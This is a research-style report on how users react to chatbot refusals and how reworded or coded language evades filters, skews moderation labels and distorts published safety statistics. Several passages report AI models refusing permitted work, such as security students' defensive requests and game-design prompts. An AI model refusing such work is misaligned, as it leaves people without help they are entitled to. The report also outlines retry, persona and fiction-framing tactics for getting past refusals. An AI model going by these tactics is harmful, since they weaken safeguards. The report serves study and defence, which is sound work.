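In the threshold example, rewording changes a request's score but not what the person wants. People can also change in ways the designer would welcome. Buying books without reading them games the admissions rule, but a student who reads them may do better at school. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who choose between gaming and real improvement, which differ in cost and chance of success. It identifies conditions under which a company can design a rule that prevents gaming and makes real improvement the better choice.

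With a filter, real change would mean dropping a harmful request and asking for something permitted. But many people who reword a request were asking for something permitted from the start. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) defines gaming as behaviour that makes people "appear more eligible for beneficial decisions than they are". By this definition, the home canner who rewords her question about botulinum toxin isn't gaming the filter, because the policy already entitles her to an answer. She is correcting the filter's mistake, and the paper treats such corrections as a benefit that can offset the harm from gaming.

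Whether someone is gaming the filter depends on what the policy entitles them to, not on the words they use. If the canner falsely says she is a food inspector, her phrasing is adversarial, but she gets only what the policy already allowed her. A poisoner who types the same sentence is gaming the filter. The standard models avoid this difficulty by assuming that the designer can eventually learn the truth about each person. A bank learns whether a borrower repaid, but a chatbot company rarely finds out what a user did with an answer.

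### Where the models fit chatbots badly

Chatbot users differ from loan applicants mainly in how easily they can try again. A borrower who misjudges a bank's rule loses the loan, but a user who wrongly believes the threshold is 0.5 can reword the refused request a little more and resend it. A few attempts will take her below the actual threshold of 0.4, even if she never learns what it is. Much of the harm that Ghalme and colleagues found should therefore disappear for persistent users but remain for those who give up after one refusal.

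Easy rewording also weakens the designer's defence. In the example, the designer could stop every harmful request by lowering the threshold by 0.2, because no user would find it worthwhile to lower a score by more than that. If lowering a score by 0.1 takes 0.25 units of effort instead of 1, users will find it worthwhile to go down by almost 0.8. The threshold would then have to be below zero to stop everyone who starts at 0.6, so the filter would block every request. To avoid that, the company needs a check that rewording cannot easily fool, such as one on the chatbot's answer, or it has to deter repeated attempts. Message limits and account penalties deter them, but also burden honest users who retry.

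Users also share what they find, but in most of the models each person adapts separately. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) notes that in most earlier work, the institution deploys a rule and users respond only once. On a forum, one person can spend an evening finding wording that works, and thousands can then copy it with almost no effort. Shared advice may also be wrong, and often is when a filter behaves partly at random. The models usually rest on the assumption that people observe decisions correctly, which is doubtful for chatbots that give soft refusals and for social platforms that quietly reduce a post's reach. The assumption that rewording has a drawback is more realistic for social media, where a creator who adopts a new code can lose part of the audience.

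Finally, Milli and colleagues could reduce every rule to a threshold on a single score because they assumed that looking more deserving always takes more effort. Requests in ordinary language can't be ordered this way. Changing one word may make a request look much less suspicious without changing its meaning, while a more thorough rewrite may leave the score unchanged and ruin the answer. Hardt and colleagues proved that without convenient assumptions about effort, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that is merely better than its close alternatives.

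A threshold also cannot separate a harmful request from a harmless one if both get the same score. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about a lethal dose in the same words, so a filter that uses only the wording must treat them alike. To tell them apart, it needs other information, such as the earlier conversation or the account's history, which users can also try to manipulate.

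## Whether refusals push honest users towards adversarial phrasing

In the models of strategic classification, people with permitted requests disguise them if the filter is strict and rewording is easy. Real chatbot users may not. The claim that opaque filters teach honest people to write like attackers holds only if four things are true:

1. Chatbots refuse honest requests.
2. Candour about who is asking, and why, does not help, or makes a refusal more likely.
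3. Rewording the request does help.
4. Users notice this and carry the new way of writing over to later requests.

Chatbots refuse some honest requests. There is less evidence about candour and rewording, and most of it comes from models released in 2024. Nobody appears to have tested whether the habit of rewording carries over.

### Security students who explained themselves

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of American students defend working computer systems against professional hackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests for AI help from the contest, each with a single reply. Defenders and attackers may ask the same question, such as how a piece of malware survives a restart. The students all had permission to defend the systems, so the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake.

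The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 per cent. Students who wanted help securing a system's settings were refused most often (43.8 per cent), followed by those analysing malware (34.3 per cent). Those who asked about reading system logs were never refused.

The researchers also searched the requests for 11 alarming terms, such as "exploit" and "payload", and for signs of authorisation, such as the name of the contest or "blue team" (the usual term for the defending side).

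| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| With an alarming term | 30.5% |
| Without an alarming term | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With a sign of authorisation, after rewriting to remove it | 13.7% |
| With an alarming term and a sign of authorisation | 50.0% |
| With an alarming term but no sign of authorisation | 28.7% |

The models refused students who said they had permission almost twice as often as those who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may signal to the model that a request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned to associate such statements with attackers, who often pretend to be security researchers.

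A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that students probably mention permission when they are about to ask for something that sounds bad, and the models would have refused many of those requests anyway. The rewriting test handles this problem better because the technical request stays the same. One student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors, and Llama refused. The researchers then had an AI model rewrite the request. The rewrite changed a "competition try-out" to a "challenge" and the training of "cyber athletes" to improving "our skills", and Llama gave a full answer. The new version still mentioned a security challenge, so it is hard to say why Llama's response changed.

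Judging by the percentages, only about 130 requests contained a sign of authorisation, and removing it eliminated roughly ten refusals. Chance could explain a good part of that. The paper also describes the rewritten requests as ones the models had refused, and reports no test of resending the originals unchanged. Some would probably have passed on a second attempt by chance alone.

The 50 per cent figure is even weaker, because it is consistent with the other percentages only if about ten requests contained both an alarming term and a sign of authorisation, and the models refused five of them.

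Both searches were crude. The signs of authorisation included "our network", which does not clearly state permission, and "defender", which is also part of the name of Microsoft's antivirus software. The search for refusals looked for phrases such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. Such answers are more likely when the request contains an alarming term, so the search may have exaggerated the effect of those terms on refusals.

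Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand, half of which the search had labelled refusals. They judged 35 per cent of the 200 to be refusals and agreed with the search on 80 per cent, which implies about 35 false alarms and five missed refusals. If the same error rates held for all 2,390 replies, about 100 of the 291 recorded refusals would really be answers, and the search would have missed about 100 other refusals. The overall refusal rate of 12.2 per cent could then be about right even though many individual labels were wrong.

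The study is good evidence that these models refused many honest requests and that mentioning permission did not help, but weaker evidence that doing so made things worse.

The study by Campbell and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt that users can get past a model by avoiding certain words. They trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83, while one that used only whether the request contained alarming terms or signs of authorisation scored 0.57. The theory of banned words that many of Gao's Reddit users held would therefore have been a poor guide for the students.

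### Newer models

Chatbots still refuse harmless requests in 2026. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested recent models on interactive story design tasks such as writing dialogue, inventing puzzles and drawing maps. Claude Fable 5 rejected four of the prompts as "violative cyber content", and again when the researchers repeated them. Two of the four asked for puzzles and one for a system of rules. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital.

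The original tasks include about 44 text prompts, so Fable 5 refused roughly one in eleven. The researchers chose the prompts to cover different design tasks, not to measure refusals, so this rate is not an estimate of how often the model refuses ordinary users.

Some of the refusals they met across the various models went away when they sent the prompt again, and others only after they added that the content was fictional. Being open about the request therefore helped in some of these cases, although it did not help the students. One possible reason is that a model can compare a statement about the requested content with the rest of the prompt, but usually cannot check a user's claim to have permission.

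Some models refused for reasons unrelated to safety. One declined to describe a character's childhood fear of bananas on the grounds that it had no information about such a game and should not make things up. The researchers solved this by telling the models to act as a narrative designer who invents content. Attackers also assign roles to chatbots and present their requests as fiction, so the corrected prompts partly resemble jailbreaks, although everything the researchers added was true.

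### What people do after a refusal

The best survey evidence comes from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025). In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 adults who were close to representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. About a third used a chatbot at least once a week, and they analysed answers from 906 of these regular users.

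Of the 834 people who answered a question about refusals, 58 per cent had never met one. Among those who had, 338 said whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce something it had at first deliberately refused. Two-thirds of them had tried (231 people, or about a quarter of all the regular users). About half of the 231 wanted specific information, and similar numbers were exploring the chatbot's limits or amusing themselves, though they could give more than one reason. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another felt that the chatbot had misunderstood and that "I was doing nothing wrong".

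Grosse and Ebert define jailbreaking broadly, as any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits. Their survey question therefore covers users who typed an elaborate trick as well as those who explained more clearly what they meant or just asked again. The answers don't show whether the attempt worked or whether the provider's policy allowed the request. Some users who were exploring limits may have asked for something forbidden to see the refusal. The survey shows that regular users often push back after a refusal, but it doesn't show that they disguise their requests.

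In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large public collections of people's conversations with free chatbots on research websites, and took advantage of the randomness in the models' replies. For example, ten conversations in the logs begin with the same request for a synopsis in which one character from the film *Encanto* hypnotises another. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. If a model refuses some near-identical requests and answers others by chance, any difference in what the users do next is probably due to the refusal.

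Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and collection. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023. The other six combinations showed no clear effect.

Most users in these logs stopped writing after a refusal. Across the 13 combinations, the model refused the first request in about 22,200 conversations, and the user sent another message in only 3,046 of them, or 14 per cent. Many users also stop after getting an answer, so the refusals don't explain all of these endings. An AI model sorted the follow-up messages. Of those that weren't blank, 58 per cent repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20 per cent used tactics typical of jailbreaks, such as invented personas, manipulation or threats. After an ordinary answer, 6.5 per cent of follow-ups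 used such tactics.

Fewer than 3 per cent of refused conversations continued with a jailbreak tactic in the next message. The true share of users who tried one is probably higher, because the count misses people who open a new conversation for their next attempt.

The gap between 20 and 6.5 per cent may not support the claim, because these may not be honest users. Kireyev included only requests in which OpenAI's moderation software found at least a slight sign of risk, and some of them clearly broke the rules. Some users began by pasting in a well-known jailbreak prompt, so their adversarial phrasing came before the refusal. Kireyev also sorted the follow-up messages without the careful matching used in the main analysis, so people who met a refusal may have been more inclined to use such tactics from the start.

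In the GPT-3.5 conversations, 41 per cent of the messages after a refusal were blank. A blank message makes the model reply again, and in a spot check the model often produced what it had just refused. So there is better evidence that retrying works than that rewording does. Since users tend to credit the new words when a second attempt passes, they could learn from refusals to reword even if rewording made no difference.

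Other users argue with the refusal. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from WildChat and ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations. When an answer contained a refusal, the odds that the user would dispute it instead of accepting it were about twice as high as for other answers, and almost three times as high in conversations that began as a search for information. Users were also more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation after a refusal.

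Someone who tells a chatbot that it is wrong is not disguising what they want. But Biswas and Lin considered only answers that contained something the user could check, so they left out refusals with no other content. They also left out users who did not reply.

People who give up are the hardest to study. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a pilot of a system for collecting users' experiences of AI. One participant stopped after a long coding session because more troubleshooting seemed like too much work. Another became frustrated and "just resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well". Both were reacting to poor answers, not refusals, but one DALL-E user in Gao's sample retreated in much the same way after repeated warnings.

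Logs also cannot show how many people take a refused request to another service. WildChat comes from a single website, so anyone who leaves for a competitor disappears from the data. *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations from five services, but it does not follow people from one service to another and includes only conversations that someone chose to publish. Switching would be easy for many people. In the British survey, 93 per cent of regular users used ChatGPT, 36 per cent used Microsoft's Copilot and 21 per cent used Google's Gemini.

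### Clarification or disguise

Perhaps most people who reword a refused request are just explaining themselves better. Users often restate requests even when they haven't been refused. Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, studied about 250,000 writing sessions on Bing Copilot and 68,000 on WildChat, all with at least one follow-up message. Restating or expanding the original request was among the most common kinds of follow-up, and the common kinds appeared in 18 to 30 per cent of sessions. Rewording a request is therefore not a sign of evasion on its own. Kireyev's results are consistent with this, since plain retries and rephrasings were about three times as common as jailbreak tactics. However, a rephrased request can contain a lie that neither a person nor an AI model would notice.

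To tell whether a user's new wording clarifies a request or disguises it, it helps to imagine a reviewer who applies the provider's policy and believes the wording, then learns everything the user knows about the request and the reason for it. The wording was honest if this only adds to what the reviewer believed, and a disguise if the reviewer has to correct any of it.

| Change of wording | What the reviewer must correct | Result |
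|---|---|---|
| The home canner asks how to make jars of beans safe, without naming the toxin | Nothing | Honest |
| The home canner says she is a food inspector | Her job | Disguise |
| A student at the contest leaves out that he has permission | Nothing | Honest |
| A game designer adds that the content is fictional | Nothing | Honest |
| An attacker adds that the content is fictional | The purpose | Disguise |

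The game designer and the attacker may add the same sentence. The test depends on facts about the user that logs rarely contain, so nobody can apply it reliably to a single message.

A series of attempts can reveal more than a single message. A user who claims to be a nurse in one message and a novelist researching a murder in the next has probably misstated something, while one who adds details to a question about home canning, such as the jar size and type of canner, is probably clarifying it. But careful attackers keep their stories consistent, so reviewers can use a log to detect some false claims but not to establish that a request is honest.

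By this test, the contest study does not show that refusals push honest people into lying. Where removing the sign of authorisation helped, the student would have got an answer by leaving out something true. But the request then contains less to distinguish the student from an attacker, so honest users can come to write more like attackers without deceiving anyone. Verified access for professionals avoids this problem because the provider checks credentials once instead of judging authorisation from each prompt.

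### Whether the habit carries over

Refusals change how honest people write in general only if the effect outlasts the conversation in which the refusal happened. Kireyev's study covers only the message right after a refusal. In the British survey, 117 people had tried more than once to get something a chatbot had refused, but the survey had no question about whether they had begun to phrase other requests differently.

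Chatbot users develop habits in how they ask for things. *Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2025) separated what WildChat users asked for from how they asked for it. It followed 2,092 people who had started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. As these people gained experience, their way of asking varied less from one request to the next. A trick picked up early could therefore become permanent.

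The same users also tended to include more context in their twentieth request than in their first. Someone who had learned to hide things from the filter might include less, but context in this study includes any text users paste in for the chatbot to work on, so the increase may have nothing to do with openness. Zhu and colleagues did not examine refusals.

A better source of data now exists. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people in the United States and four European countries. The histories contain about 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026, and the average participant had been active for almost two years. By comparison, nearly 95 per cent of the people in WildChat appear in only one conversation, and they knew in advance that others would read it. The researchers have used the donated histories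 to study topics, personal disclosures and who steers the conversation, but not the effects of refusals. They plan to delete the data within three years of finishing their research.

A researcher could use these histories to compare how the same person wrote before and after a first refusal, looking only at later requests on unrelated subjects. More claims about the user's job, or more requests presented as fiction, would support the idea that the habit carries over. People's writing also changes for other reasons, so the comparison would need similar users who had not been refused. Kireyev's method of matching near-identical requests would be ideal, but 300 people probably sent too few such requests.

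An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could give volunteers a series of permitted tasks, have the chatbot refuse the first request from a randomly chosen half, and compare how the two halves worded their remaining requests. Because the researchers would have assigned each volunteer a role and a purpose, they could count how many later prompts misrepresented either. No volunteer would need to ask for anything harmful, so the experiment would avoid the main ethical objection to varying refusals at random, that some people would receive dangerous answers.

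## What changed wording does to classifiers, labels and incident data

Even if someone rewords only one refused request, the new wording goes into the company's records without the person's reason for choosing it.

### From a message to a published figure

A message typically passes through several stages before it counts towards a statistic. A classifier flags some of what users write, and reviewers label some of the flagged items. Engineers train the next classifier on those labels, and the company publishes a count. Changed wording can cause a mistake at any of these stages, and the mistake carries through to later stages.

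Suppose people send 1,000 harmful messages a week, 800 in plain words and 200 in code. The classifier flags 90 per cent of the plain messages and 10 per cent of the coded ones. Reviewers recognise all the plain messages they see but misread half of the coded ones as harmless. Some months later, people send 500 messages a week in plain words and 500 in code, and nothing else has changed.

| | Plain, at first | Coded, at first | Plain, later | Coded, later |
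|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages sent | 800 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged | 720 | 20 | 450 | 50 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 720 | 10 | 450 | 25 |

Confirmed cases fall 35 per cent, from 730 to 475, although people are sending as many harmful messages as before. A regulator who saw only the confirmed cases would probably conclude that the service had become safer.

The labels are already misleading in the first week. Coded messages make up a fifth of the harm but little more than 1 per cent of the confirmed cases, because 180 of the 200 coded messages never reach a reviewer. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. In the standard example of bail, a court finds out whether a defendant will offend while on bail only if a judge grants it. Similarly, a company finds out whether a message was harmful only if it reaches a reviewer.

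The company can't discover the gap by testing its classifier on reviewed messages. In the example, the classifier had flagged every confirmed case, so it appears to have missed nothing. On social media, reports from other users fill part of the gap, but a private chatbot conversation usually has no third person to report it.

Retraining can widen the gap. If engineers treat unflagged messages as harmless examples, the next classifier trains on 190 harmful coded messages labelled harmless and only 10 labelled harmful, so it will tend to classify the code as harmless. The theory of performative prediction doesn't rule this out, and the earlier example of a filter that stabilised after retraining depended on reviewers labelling everything correctly.

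*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how much harm goes unlabelled. In a random set of posts from the social network Bluesky, human annotators found 27 that deserved a warning label, and Bluesky had labelled six of them. Ten of the 27 contained the kinds of harm that Bluesky labels automatically, and its automatic system had labelled six of those ten. None of the posts that depended on human moderators had a label, probably because moderators usually see only posts that somebody has reported or a system has flagged.

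Because the sample has only 27 posts, the true share that Bluesky labels could be from about 11 to 41 per cent. Coded wording did not necessarily cause the misses. The annotators disagreed a good deal about labels such as "rude" and "intolerant", so some of the missed posts may have been borderline.

Some messages go unlabeled because no category covers them. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) examines 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks, including those behind moderation tools from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Of these categories, 104 describe what a model says, 25 describe what a user intends, and 15 describe the user's own situation or the effect on the user. The other 30 were defined too vaguely to sort. None of the 144 sorted categories covers a child who tells a chatbot that another person is hurting them.

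Their example is a child who asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. A reviewer could understand this message and still have no suitable label for it. Companies may use additional categories internally, but nobody could count such messages using the published categories.

### When a code word becomes slang

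Missed messages make a problem look smaller than it is, but a code word that becomes popular can make it look much larger and make the people in trouble harder to find.

If people use a code word for suicidal feelings 1,000 times a week, and the writer is at risk in 600 of those cases, an alert on the word is right 60 per cent of the time. If the word then becomes slang for being tired or embarrassed, weekly uses might rise to 100,000, including 900 by people at risk. The alert would then be right only 0.9 per cent of the time.

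This effect is called dilution. The alert still picks up every use of the word by someone at risk, but a team that can read 1,000 alerts a week now finds about nine of these uses instead of 600. A chart of alerts would show a hundredfold rise, although uses by people at risk have increased by only half. If the company drops the alert, it misses all 900 of those uses. If it retrains a classifier on the new labels, more than 99 per cent of the examples containing the word will be harmless, and the classifier will learn to ignore the word unless it can use the rest of the message.

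"Unalive" has probably gone some way down this road, but there seem to be no public figures on who uses it and why.

Ordinary language can cause the same difficulty without any coded words. Egal and Taskin point out that children often say things like "my dad yelled at me". A classifier sensitive enough to catch real disclosures of abuse would also flag thousands of everyday complaints. Child-protection services already receive too many referrals. Sending them these complaints would add more, and the burden would fall mostly on families they serve badly.

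### Reviewers who misread the words

Human reviewers can correct a classifier's mistakes only if they understand what they read. Gamers say "let him cook" to praise a player who is doing well and to mock one who is about to lose. A reviewer who knows the phrase only as praise will approve a message that the recipient experiences as bullying.

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested how well people and AI models understood 100 expressions that children and young teenagers use online. It compared 24 people aged 11 to 14 with 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four AI models.

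| Group | Recognised the basic meaning | Recognised the possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 92% |
| Parents | 68% | 35% |
| Moderators | 72% | 38% |
| AI models | 58–68% | 33–42% |

The moderators often knew what an expression meant but not how people used it to hurt each other. They did about as well as the models, so replacing a classifier with a human reviewer would not have solved the problem.

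The gap between young people and everyone else is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The study scored the models against young people's own interpretations, which favours people of the same age. The models had to explain each expression on its own, whereas a moderator can often read the messages around it. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, are also old. The study is best read as a warning about moderators' knowledge of slang, not as an estimate of what current models miss.

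Specialists disagree even about wording they understand. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 10,003 messages that express distress indirectly, mostly from Singaporean sources. Three clinicians and three peer-support workers labelled the same 30 messages for what the writer intended, why they might have written it and how a helper should respond. The researchers measured agreement between two people as the number of labels both used divided by the number at least one of them used, so 1 means identical labels. Agreement averaged 0.51 among the peer-support workers and 0.55 among the clinicians.

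Some of this disagreement is about the best response, not the meaning. But it still affects published figures, because the people who write the labels set the standard. Tan and colleagues made automated versions of the six practitioners and used them to judge replies from AI systems. The same replies from OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra met every recommendation 65 per cent of the time by one peer-support worker's standards and 91 per cent by another's. Part of the difference arose because some practitioners asked for more than others.

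### People who describe distress indirectly

Missing changed wording has more serious consequences when the filter is also used to offer help. Many services respond to words about suicide or self-harm by showing a helpline or changing how a chatbot replies. Someone who avoids those words to keep a post online or a conversation private may not get that response.

*Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* (Haime and Biddle, 2025) compared plain and coded searches on four platforms. On Instagram, TikTok and Tumblr, plain searches for suicide and self-harm returned sources of support instead of posts. Coded searches on the same three platforms got around this block and led to more graphic and harmful posts, and to further coded hashtags.

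The fourth platform, Tellmi, is a small mental health service for young people where humans do all the moderation. Coded searches there returned only harmless discussions. But human moderation takes a lot of staff time. Nobody could post between 11 pm and 8.30 am, when the moderators were offline, and Tellmi also restricted posting when it was busy.

Chatbots have no search page to block, so filtering depends on whether the model or a classifier recognises what a person means. *InvisibleBench* (2025) tested four models on 17 scenarios about caring for a relative. Some scenarios included a direct statement, such as wanting to die, and others included only a hint.

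| Model | Direct statements detected | Hints detected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 31% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 43% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 5% |

Every model did worse on hints than on direct statements. However, the test had only 17 scenarios, and the researchers describe the scoring, done by another AI model, as provisional. The low scores for direct statements may also mean that the test required more than simple recognition. The difference between direct and indirect wording is more believable than the percentages, particularly since *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) also found that models struggled with indirect wording.

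Axios' *Study* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with leading chatbots. Newer models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the person's distress should have been clear from the conversation. A request for help with writing may contain none of the words that a classifier flags.

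Egal and Taskin found a similar pattern when they sent five invented messages from children to six chatbots in August 2026. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child described abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret. None clearly recognised it in two other messages, where the child hinted at distress or mentioned being hurt while asking about something else. None of the 30 replies included the open, neutral follow-up question that specialists recommend when a child has revealed only part of a story. The researchers scored the replies themselves and agreed on 24 of them before discussing the rest.

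Pictures and jokes can also make self-harm content harder for classifiers to detect. *FigSIM* (Chen, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) tested three moderation tools on 1,049 memes from a Reddit forum for jokes about suicide. Among memes that expressed suicidal thoughts, Microsoft's tool flagged 62 per cent as self-harm content, OpenAI's 48 per cent and Meta's 39 per cent. Microsoft's tool flagged memes about wishing to be dead slightly less often than memes with no sign of suicidal feeling (27 per cent compared with 30 per cent). It also tended to give lower scores to memes that used metaphor, wordplay or irony than to literal memes of the same severity.

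Given these percentages, a count of flagged memes would probably be a poor measure of how many people are expressing suicidal thoughts. The percentages are not rates of missed harm, though, because a meme about such thoughts may be a way of coping that the platform allows.

A flag also gives little information about how urgent a case is. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, had a psychiatrist sort 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis into four levels of severity, from a general mention of suicide to an attempt. They then compared these levels with the scores from OpenAI's moderation tool, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a tool finds most of the right cases and raises few false alarms. The tool's F1 was 0.86 for separating the two most severe levels from the other two, but only 0.40 on average across the four levels, because it put too many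 posts in the most severe one.

Even the first score is less impressive than it looks, because about 65 per cent of the posts belonged to the two severe levels, and a program that called every post severe would have scored 0.79. A general language model did better across the four levels, scoring 0.56, when its instructions included a clinician's definitions. All the posts came from a forum about suicide, so the study doesn't measure how often the tool would miss such a post elsewhere.

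Companies already publish figures based on this kind of detection. Krishnan and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that more than 1.2 million people a week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which leaves out people who only hint. Krishnan and colleagues also describe a California law that requires operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods and to report annually to the state from July 2027. If users learn to avoid the words that trigger a response, the reported numbers could fall even though just as many people need help.

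*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* warns that some teenagers who know adults are monitoring them use coded terms or move to less monitored apps. It also warns against treating a fall in suicidal language as proof that fewer people are suicidal, because writing about distress can be a way of getting support. A more sensitive detector could therefore drive away some of the people it is meant to help.

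*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, reports that there is almost no research on how well the chatbots people use detect suicide risk as a conversation unfolds. Simulations suggest that chatbots often fail to detect this risk when a young person speaks indirectly or spreads the signs over several messages.

### Do classifiers decay over time?

A classifier that isn't updated should gradually get worse as users change their language. *HALTT* (2026), a project on the history of hateful words, cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which hate-speech classifiers did much worse on text from a different period than their training data. Those classifiers were smaller and less capable than today's language models, so the result may not apply to them.

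*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 3,000 Reddit posts from a Singaporean collection covering 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on 2017 posts to 0.60 on 2022 posts. The researchers attribute falls like this to changes in language that the models failed to follow.

Most of GPT-4o's fall in F1 score can be explained by hateful posts being rarer in the later sample. They made up about half of the 2017 sample but only about three-tenths of the 2022 sample, as calculated from the scores of a model that called every post harmless. When hateful posts are rarer, a tool with the same error rates raises more false alarms for each hateful post it catches, which lowers its F1 score. The published scores imply that GPT-4o caught about 81 per cent of hateful posts in both years, but wrongly flagged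 about 31 per cent of harmless posts in 2017 and 36 per cent in 2022, so its performance did decline modestly. All the posts predate the end of GPT-4o's training data, so the test did not cover language that appeared after training.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of new words. The researchers replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent word of the same meaning, which should not affect whether the sentence is hateful. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict more than 10 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did so 9 per cent of the time and Perspective, Google's tool for scoring abusive comments, 3 per cent. OpenAI's moderation tool never changed its verdict, but only because it gave every sentence the same one.

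New vocabulary can therefore change a model's decisions even when the meaning stays the same. But these studies don't show how quickly a current filter loses accuracy in use. A company that sees its filter's scores fall should first check whether the share of harmful content has changed.

### Better ways to read changed wording

Language models are much better than word lists at recognising words they have never seen, because they can use the rest of the sentence. In Firoozfar and colleagues' test of coded posts, three large models outperformed classifiers trained on labelled examples. Two simpler methods, which looked for words that appear in similar contexts to known code words, did worst. They classified only 52 and 59 per cent of the posts correctly, which is about as accurate as calling every post uncoded.

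The advantage depends on the language. Firoozfar and colleagues also gave the models 800 Google Maps reviews in Chinese, about half of which contained coded language. Without a description of the kinds of code, GPT-5.4 classified 58 per cent correctly and DeepSeek V4 55 per cent, hardly better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 72 per cent correctly without the description and 81 per cent with it. Good results in English are therefore weak evidence about what a filter misses in other languages.

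A language model will still fail to detect text if users alter it enough, as the falling detection curves of Fillies and colleagues showed. A model that reads the altered words correctly may also repeat old mistakes if developers train it on labels from reviewers who misread those words.

A company might instead treat the disguise itself as a warning sign. Suppose that one post in 1,000 is harmful, and that people disguise half of the harmful posts but only one in 20 of the harmless ones. About 1 per cent of disguised posts would then be harmful, roughly ten times the rate among all posts. That might justify a closer look at disguised posts, but it would be wrong to remove them all, because nearly all of them would be harmless.

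Such a rule would also most affect people with good reasons to use coded language, such as the sex educators and queer creators in the TikTok interviews. Mehta and Giunchiglia reported that false alarms were already 23 per cent more common for expressions used in minority youth communities.

A third approach monitors the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, before it produces an answer. Developers can train a small classifier on the activations or use other tools to translate them into words. If the model decodes a coded request, the activations may be similar to those for the same request in plain words, so this kind of monitor should depend less on the user's wording.

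Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at the company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also can't find a code word's hidden meaning in the model's activations if the model doesn't understand the word. This matters more when users are in distress, because failing to understand them is itself the harm, than when they ask for dangerous instructions, which a model is less likely to give if it doesn't understand the request.

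### Reviewing a random sample

A better classifier misses fewer violations, but the company doesn't know how many it still misses. To find out, the company can have people review a random sample of messages, whether or not anything flagged them. The share that breaks the policy gives an estimate of prevalence that doesn't depend on what the filter caught.

The precision depends on the size of the sample. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen items breaks the policy, the 95 per cent margin of error is approximately

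1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If reviewers checked 100,000 items and the prevalence was 0.1 per cent, they would find about 100 violations, and the company could report a prevalence between about 0.08 and 0.12 per cent. A sample of 1,000 would be nearly useless, because it would contain one violation on average and none at all more than a third of the time.

The company can use the same sample to find the gap from the first example. If a fifth of harmful messages are coded, about 20 of the 100 violations will be in code, and the classifier will have flagged only about two of them. Twenty messages are too few to train a classifier, but they are enough to show that the current one is missing coded messages. A random sample also protects against dilution, since a rise in harmless uses of a word doesn't change how many messages break the policy.

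Reviewers can misread messages even in a random sample. If they misread half of the coded ones, the estimate will still be too low. Wrongly flagging harmless messages matters even more when violations are rare. If one message in 1,000 is a violation, reviewers who also flag one harmless message in 1,000 will roughly double the measured prevalence. A company can reduce both errors by having several people read each doubtful message, including some who know the current slang.

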